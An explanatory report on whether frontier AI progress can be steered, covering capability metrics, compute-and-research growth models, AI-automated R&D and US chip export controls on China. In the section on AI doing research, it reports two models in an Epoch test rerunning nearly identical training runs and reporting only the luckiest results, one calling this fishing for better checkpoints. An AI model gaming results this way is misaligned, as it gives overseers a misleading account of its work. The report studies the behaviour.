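# Can the Pace of Frontier AI Development Be Steered? The Evidence

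## What the pace of frontier AI is and how a change in it is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial-intelligence models at a given date and, by extension, the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models are large neural networks. Their training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the network learns from large amounts of data. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The pace of frontier AI is how fast the capability of the best models rises.

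A lever is anything that might alter the pace and that someone could change or an accident did change. Examples include export controls on chips, power shortages, a funding boom, a company's decision to pause, an agreement among rivals, and a licensing law. The pace is steerable if someone could use a lever to make it noticeably different from the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise.

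One view is that competition determines the course of AI development. Several companies and at least two countries want the same thing and know much the same methods, so if one holds something back, another will build it a little later. The opposing view is that the course depends on choices about how much to invest, who may buy chips and which models to train, and that other choices would have led to a different course. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that "the labs could choose to stop."

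### Four things a lever can change

Suppose the frontier gains 2 points a month on some capability scale, and a lever that acts on the growth rate might cut this to 1.5. The frontier would then be 6 points below where it would otherwise have been after one year and 12 points below after two, and the gap would keep growing for as long as the lever stayed in effect.

A one-off delay, by contrast, creates a fixed gap. A three-month halt puts progress 6 points behind, and it stays 6 points behind if the old slope then resumes, because the whole curve has moved three months to the right. Faster progress after the delay, called catch-up, may recover some or all of the lost time.

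Many policies target developers behind the frontier. They change the lag, which is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. The lag can double while the frontier moves at the same pace as before. It can also shrink through distillation, in which a follower trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so reuses work that the leader paid for.

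A model's public release may be delayed without any change in the pace of frontier development. If a company finishes a model and waits four months to release it, the model is already part of the frontier during that time, and the company can use it to build the next one.

### What each measure catches and misses

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, counted in operations or in chips. It appeals to policymakers because chips are physical goods that customs officers can count. But compute is an input, and it predicts a model's capability only loosely. In data from the research group Epoch AI, training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 a month later, yet Grok 4 scores slightly lower. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, took little more than a quarter of the operations used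 for GPT-4 in 2023 and scores far higher. Much of the difference between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4 comes from algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Epoch marks its Grok 4 and GPT-5 figures as speculative and has no figure for most newer closed models.

The scores in those comparisons come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fits a statistical model to results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, and gives each AI model a single number, so that models can be compared even if they haven't been run on all the same tests. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. A model's score can change when Epoch updates its table. GPT-5.2 moved from 152.0 to 153.7 between two editions, although the model itself was the same. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes a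 more fundamental problem, which is that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A step from 150 to 155 need not be as large an improvement as a step from 130 to 135.

The time horizon tries to get round this with a unit that people understand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled human needs for each. It then runs a model on the tasks several times and fits a curve for the chance of success. If *t* is the human time and *h* the time horizon, the curve has the form

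p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 0.8. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon has nothing to do with how long a model can run by itself. It is a measure of difficulty, and the human in question is more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the code.

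*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and estimated a doubling time of about seven months. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) gave a further update in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

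| Models covered | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| since 2023 | enlarged | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| since 2024 | original | 109 days | 10 times |
| since 2024 | enlarged | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | enlarged again | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the apparent speed-up, then, comes from the change of tasks, and another part may come from how the scale measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier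 models crossed that easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of 60. But growth stayed fast on the harder part of the scale. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling about every 113 days.

The level of the time horizon is much less certain than its slope. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the task set had few tasks long enough to test the model. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it called any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation.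 A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. This is fairly good news for studying whether the pace of AI development can be steered, because steering the pace would mean changing the slope.

What the slope measures remains in dispute. Programs can check the answers to METR's older tasks automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not be general. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are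 Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. The tasks differ, so the extrapolated growth rate could still be right despite this gap. Naam's stronger objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026, though that covers only four months at one company.

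Release dates are the easiest sign of pace to observe, but also the easiest to misread. They show when a company decided to sell a model, and the gains between releases are uneven. OpenAI's November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 on the ECI, while o1, released four weeks later as the start of a new line of models trained to reason at length, scores 143. That 14-point difference is not a reasonable estimate of monthly progress.

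### Turning points into months

Most arguments about steering are about time, and the ECI gives points. The conversion is a division:

lag in months = gap in points ÷ points gained per month

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were on average 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) and four months behind the best closed models. That works out to 2 points a month, so a 3-point gap is equivalent to about six weeks.

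The four-month lag depends on a lenient rule. Epoch resamples its benchmark data many times and counts an open model as level with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the earlier leader's, the lag grows to six months and the rate falls to 1.3 points a month. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which also differ by about 8 points, came out eight and a half months apart.

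| Basis of the rate | Points per month | 3-point gap | 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's lenient rule | 2.0 | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| Epoch's strict rule | 1.3 | 2.3 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 3.2 months | 8.5 months |

The last row differs so much partly because the frontier moves in steps. Kimi K2.6 arrived in April 2026 at 151.6 points, more than eight months after GPT-5 reached 150. But the next clear step up, Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, came only in November 2025. Epoch counts from the last day the old leader was still the best model available, so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it appeared. Both figures are correct, but they measure slightly different gaps.

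Dividing a gap in points by the frontier's monthly gain also assumes that the frontier has moved at a constant rate. Suppose the frontier gained 1 point a month for years, switched to 2 points a month two months ago, and is now 8 points ahead of a follower. It gained 4 of those points in the last two months and the other 4 in the four months before, so the follower is where the frontier was six months ago. Dividing by today's rate gives four months, and dividing by the old rate gives eight. None of these figures predicts when the follower will reach today's frontier, because that depends on the follower's own speed. Judging a policy by the size of the gap in points can also be misleading, because a follower that stays exactly four months behind will go from 4 points behind to 8 once the frontier has moved at double speed for four months.

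The real trend does seem to have steepened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The factor drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) calculates that a gap of 1.6 or 1.7 points is three weeks of progress on METR's new trend line of 29 points a year, and nearly six weeks on the earlier, slower line. The same post redraws the graph with a jump at the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR rejects a jump alone, but a jump with a smaller rise in slope also fits well, and it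 leads to a different forecast for the following year than a rise in slope without a jump.

Opinions differ on how long such an acceleration lasts. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about ten times a year. It predicted a return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so easily. The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months still corresponds to growth of ten times a year.

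### Why cause is hard to establish

Epoch AI found that every model to lead the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Because there is only one frontier, researchers can't compare it with a second one that a given event didn't affect. They have to estimate how the frontier would have developed without the event.

The inputs also rise and fall together. A company that raises more money buys chips, hires researchers and runs more experiments in the same year. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with interviews and internal data on compute, headcount and AI use, far more than outsiders normally get. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They tentatively estimate that AI's own help accounts for about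 80% of the acceleration, and they think other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

Companies never publish much of the relevant evidence. They sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and an intervention that slowed an unreleased model would not show up on a public chart. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is probably sincere, and it makes the problem close to permanent, because competitors could use the facts that best explain the pace to speed up their own work.

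Effects also take time to appear. If a company can't get chips this spring, its data centre will lack them in the winter, and so will a training run after that. The resulting model may be weaker, but it might not reach the public until the following year, after several other things have changed.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event sharply changes one input, so the effects of that change may be visible afterward. A fire that closed a memory-chip factory would be an example. The AI companies would not have chosen it, so the state of their research could not have caused it. Such events are rare, and most are small compared with the growth of the whole industry.

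When a policy affects AI developers in one country but not another, a change in the lag between the two countries can be evidence of the policy's effect. But the countries also differ in many other ways that could affect the lag. And if the policy slows the country that is behind, the lag may still stay the same because that country can make up the loss by copying the leader.

Growth models, such as the equations that link compute to the time horizon, can give a numerical estimate for any counterfactual, but these estimates call for caution because they assume that a past correlation is causal. They deserve more trust for small departures from the trend than for a halt or a tenfold cut.

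Company statements rank lower, even though companies are well informed. A firm that wants customers, investors or lighter regulation has reasons to describe its progress, or the harm a rule would do to it, in ways that serve those aims. An outside assessment with access to internal data, like METR's, ranks well above a press release, even when heavily redacted. Historical analogy is the weakest evidence. Another technology's record can show that some kind of slowdown is possible, but it gives no estimate in months for AI.

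## How computing power and research effort turn into capability

Export controls, power shortages and funding booms all affect AI partly by changing how much compute developers have. Estimating how such a change affects the pace of AI development requires a model that links compute to capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using two equations and METR's time horizon. In their model, the pace depends very strongly on compute, and much of the later work bears on whether the dependence is that strong.

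### From compute to time horizon

Developers use research compute to train the models they intend to release and to run experiments on how to train better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%.

The first equation covers training:

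Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon in minutes, and C is the number of operations used for training. A is a multiplier on C that reflects the quality of the methods. If A doubles, a developer can use the same compute to train a model that would previously have needed twice as much, so AC is the "effective" compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how methods improve:

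dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. At λ = 1, doubling E doubles the speed of improvement, and at lower values it less than doubles it. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each further 10% improvement takes more experiments than the last. Economists have long used an equation of this form for research in general.

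Dividing both sides by A turns the speed into a growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, and so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Methods improve at a steady rate only while experimental compute keeps growing. If that compute stopped growing, methods would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

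The last step puts the two equations together. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant exponential rates, which fits the equation only if γ was also constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

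Suppose the time horizon is 12 hours, about where Claude Opus 4.6 stood, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The target is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. At one doubling every seven months, reaching it takes about 27 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes 14 months and reaching the target takes about 53. The delay grows with each doubling, so a 24-hour horizon, one doubling away, would come only seven months late.

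### The test and the forecast

If γ is constant, a log-log plot of time horizon against compute should be a straight line for models trained with the same methods, and the slope should be the same for families trained with different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. Each family comes in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so compute varies while A hardly does.

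A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The calculation lets each pairing of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest one short of data. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

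This evidence, from only two families, moderately supports the first equation. It doesn't support the second, since nobody varied the amount of experimental compute to see how fast methods improved. The claim that algorithmic progress depends on compute was a starting assumption.

The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, under which compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI systems then reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach them seven years later than under the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after compute growth slows. Letting γ decline as compute grows fits the data slightly better and lengthens the delays further. Week-long tasks at 50% reliability then arrive seven years late instead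 of two.

So far, progress has been faster than even their no-slowdown projection. That projection reaches month-long tasks in 2029, and a week is about two doublings shorter than a month, so it should reach week-long tasks in late 2027 or 2028. The newest models were already finishing week-long tasks by late 2026. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, task length grows from 12 hours to a month in 14 months, or in 27 months if the growth rate halves.

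The faster trend is also hard to reconcile with time horizon growing in strict proportion to compute. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025. If that relationship still held, a horizon growing tenfold a year would require research compute to grow roughly tenfold a year too, but an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has the world's stock of AI chips growing 3.3 times a year. A single company's compute can grow faster than the industry's, and METR's changes to its tasks account for part of the steeper trend. But METR found that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so something besides compute seems to have made the trend steeper.

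### Whether compute or labour limits research

The second equation leaves out labour. Whitfill and colleagues tried a variant that replaces E with E^(1−α) L^α, where L is the number of researchers and α is the weight of their labour. Using an estimate of 0.67 for α at OpenAI, they found that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

Giving labour two thirds of the weight in research changes the answer little, for two reasons. Training compute raises capability directly, regardless of research progress, and the calculation assumes that OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of only 1.6 a year, much more slowly than its compute. Other estimates have staff at frontier companies growing by a factor of two to three a year. With those numbers, the same calculation gives a cut of roughly 37 to 42%, which still leaves compute as the main driver.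 But the result depends on labour growing slowly, which is a much safer assumption for people than for AI agents.

The variant also assumes that researchers and compute can replace each other to a fixed degree. If they are strong complements, extra researchers would add almost nothing without chips to run experiments on. A 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how well one can replace the other, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the findings were inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of each and compare the results, or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the compute. A good estimate of how well one can replace the other would do more to establish how effective chip restrictions can be than further refining the growth equations.

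### How far better methods depend on scale

The equations above and the standard historical estimates both rest on the assumption that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor whether the training run is small or large. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and found that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year.

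To try to find out which inventions produced that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, swapped components of a small modern model for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the move from the older LSTM network to the transformer used in today's language models, made a 7.9-fold difference. Even with published estimates for inventions they had not tested, the total was less than 100-fold.

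They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to typical 2023 compute budgets gives an advantage of 352 times. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Measured logarithmically, 88% of it comes from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale.

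So a developer that had stayed at very small budgets would have gained perhaps a factor of 20 from a decade of new methods, less than it would have gained from better hardware. If this pattern continues, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress. Developers could not get the full benefit of existing methods, and they would find it harder to recognise good new ones, because a method that is excellent at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

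The result relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards. It is also sensitive to exactly how LSTMs improve with size. The work stops at 2023, before companies made heavy use of reinforcement learning. But the gap between the two networks already grows within the measured range.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that estimates of algorithmic progress can easily mislead because they depend on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no growth in efficiency when compared with ordinary transformers, but it improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, purely because training compute grows. A high historical rate of algorithmic progress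 is therefore weak evidence that methods would keep improving if compute stopped growing.

Estimates that include the later stages of training are higher. Whitfill and colleagues use time horizons to estimate a factor of about 3.5 a year, with an interval of 1.9 to 37. Ho's 2026 estimate is a factor of 10 a year.

### When AI does the research

Companies can add AI agents to their research workforce much faster than they can hire people. OpenAI's research staff log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This figure measures activity, and an agent's workday may be worth considerably less than a person's.

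Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three indicators that would let outsiders follow progress inside the companies. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the details. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them by type. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous.

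The rise in six months is striking, even though a Claude model did the rating. But leading 26% of the work does not necessarily account for 26% of the progress. If the tasks Claude leads were never the ones limiting research, handing them over saves staff time without advancing frontier AI much.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose which experiments to run, a skill closer to the bottleneck. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming so that coding ability doesn't affect the score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Efficiency in using experimental compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared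 with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration and still doubles about every 14.6 months.

In the growth equations, a skill like this multiplies E. A single 2.3-fold improvement would give a one-off gain worth between one and four months of progress at the old seven-month doubling time, depending on how much weight labour has. But a multiplier that kept doubling every three months would raise the growth rate of effective experiments by far more than new chips do. It is unknown whether skill on eight fixed problems carries over to a company's real research.

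*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gives reason for doubt. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper they had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its own method slowed training, and seems to have done so by reusing older ideas. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

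Two newer models fell short of the human paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training, so carrying out a known idea is evidently hard as well. The test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have done. Together with TasteVal, the result suggests that AI is already good at searching efficiently within a problem someone has set, but much less reliable at producing a new method from start to finish.

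### What self-sustaining progress would take

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own improvement with no growth in human labour or training compute. Better methods produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the added effort leads to better methods. This loop must be strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

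They estimate the required strength with the ECI, Epoch AI's capability score. Making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. They assume training efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so effort has to rise as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. The 6.5 points must therefore also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

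They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and they consider the fourfold figure an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. On either estimate, the loop falls short of the threshold, though it has probably been strengthening.

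The threshold depends heavily on how fast methods have been improving. The first column below lists the estimates from earlier in this section, and the last column shows the result of the same calculation for each, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | pretraining, allowing for scale | 23% |
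| 3 times | pretraining, any scale | 15% |
| 3.5 times | all training | 13% |
| 10 times | all training | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have been growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The claim that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is plausible but far from certain.

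Even a loop that passes the threshold could stall. Suppose training uses half its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would become twice as efficient, then stop improving until someone found a way to speed up the other process.

Dependence on scale could also stall progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of Gundlach's findings with a world where capability equals min(A, T) × T, with A the quality of methods and T the training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. AI researchers in such a world could develop much better methods that no one had enough compute to use.

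### Which levers would weaken

If software alone could sustain progress, levers that slow the growth of the chip supply would weaken the most. Export controls, shortages of chips and power, and a fall in investment would still leave developers with the chips they already had, and better methods would keep letting them do more with those chips. Some of this may be starting already. A developer whose AI needs 2.3 times less compute to get the same experimental result could lose more than half of its experimental compute and still learn as much as before, although any cut in training compute would still affect it.

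These levers would still have some effect, because AI systems doing research run on chips, and each agent uses compute that could have gone to training or experiments. A company with ten times the chips could run many more agents and test their ideas at larger scale. So a policy that kept chips from a follower might still hold it back, or even widen its lag if the leader's research accelerated first.

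Decisions about how companies use their existing compute would matter more. A pause that stopped new training runs but left thousands of AI agents searching for better methods might delay the next model while speeding up the one after it. A law that applied only above a training-compute threshold would miss gains from better methods that didn't require more compute, and a law that applied only at release would miss models that a company kept for its own research. To slow self-sustaining progress, a pause, an agreement or a law would have to cover AI research inside the companies, which is much harder for outsiders to observe than a shipment of chips.

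## What US export controls did to Chinese AI

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. No other measure has acted on compute so directly or for so long. The rules constrain Chinese developers but leave American ones free to buy, so China's lag behind the United States offers some evidence of how a compute shortage affects AI development. That evidence is imperfect because Washington repeatedly changed the rules and Chinese companies kept finding other ways to get compute.

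### How the rules changed

The first rule, from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, required a licence for a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year.

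The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. It dropped the test of connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The licence requirement began at a TPP of 4,800. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The same package tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* sets out. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. The H20 has roughly a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, so it is much better at running models than at training them.

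In April 2025 the Commerce Department froze H20 sales too by requiring licences for them. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July Nvidia announced that it would get the licences.

A larger loosening followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. These included the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and is therefore more than six times as fast as the H20. The rule caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. But Beijing blocked purchases of the H200, so the number that reached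 Chinese data centres depended on both Chinese and American policy.

None of these measures dealt properly with Chinese companies renting chips abroad. A chip in Malaysia can train a Chinese model as well as one in Shanghai. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that licence requirements depend on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces that requirement back to November 2023 and says the industry had become unsure whether it still applied. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

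The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targeted the rental of computing power itself and took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer is American, because the bureau sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. The recommender systems of online shops and social networks are exempt but can run on the same chips, so a data centre operator may have to know what its customers are computing.

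According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or in several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need a little over five months to train Kimi K2 Thinking, the Chinese company Moonshot's November 2025 flagship, and about seven years to train GPT-5. Both figures use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the new limit.

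The timing of this rule makes its effects easier to study, because it depended more on American politics than on any particular advance by a Chinese developer. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief. However, The Information had already reported that the rule was coming, in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, so the companies renting out chips and their customers could prepare.

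### What the controls did to China's compute

Chinese developers have four sources of compute: chips they import legally, chips made by Chinese companies, smuggled chips, and foreign data centres. Blablová and Rahman give figures for the first three in 2024. Most of the legal imports were weakened models, so comparing the number of chips is misleading. The last column below therefore converts each figure to the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed.

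| Source in 2024 | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia | about 1 million, mostly H20 and H800 | about 150,000 if all were H20s |
| Huawei | 200,000 Ascend 910Bs | about 76,000 |
| Smuggling | tens of thousands of top chips | tens of thousands |

Nvidia sold China five times as many chips as Huawei made, but only about twice as much total computing power if nearly all of them were H20s. Smuggled chips account for a much larger share of computing power than of chip numbers, because they are more powerful models than the H20. For comparison, the American company xAI put 100,000 H100s into a single data centre that year.

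The smuggling figure is the least reliable. The Information has since reported Nvidia chip sales to China worth more than $7 billion, which would be about 160,000 chips at the H100's launch price of $44,000. If the rules were meant to stop those sales, smuggling was much larger than "tens of thousands" implies.

Rented compute is even harder to count, because the chips never enter China and an intermediary may conceal the tenant. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions one arrangement, first reported by the New York Times, in which the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor. Chinese developers' expectations about losing this compute are a better sign of its scale. Moonshot thinks that losing all its overseas compute could double the time between its major releases, which would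 make little sense if most of its compute were in China.

### Controls on chips and controls on tools

Banning chip sales to China limits what it can buy this year. A ban on selling chipmaking tools determines whether that limit lasts, because it restricts what China can build for itself several years later.

The most important of these tools are lithography machines, which etch circuits onto silicon. The Dutch firm ASML makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Without them, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older equipment, and Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of its advanced chips work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. SMIC therefore has to make at least 1.8 times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* tightened the controls on chipmaking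 further, and restrictions on the fast memory that AI chips need came in around the same time.

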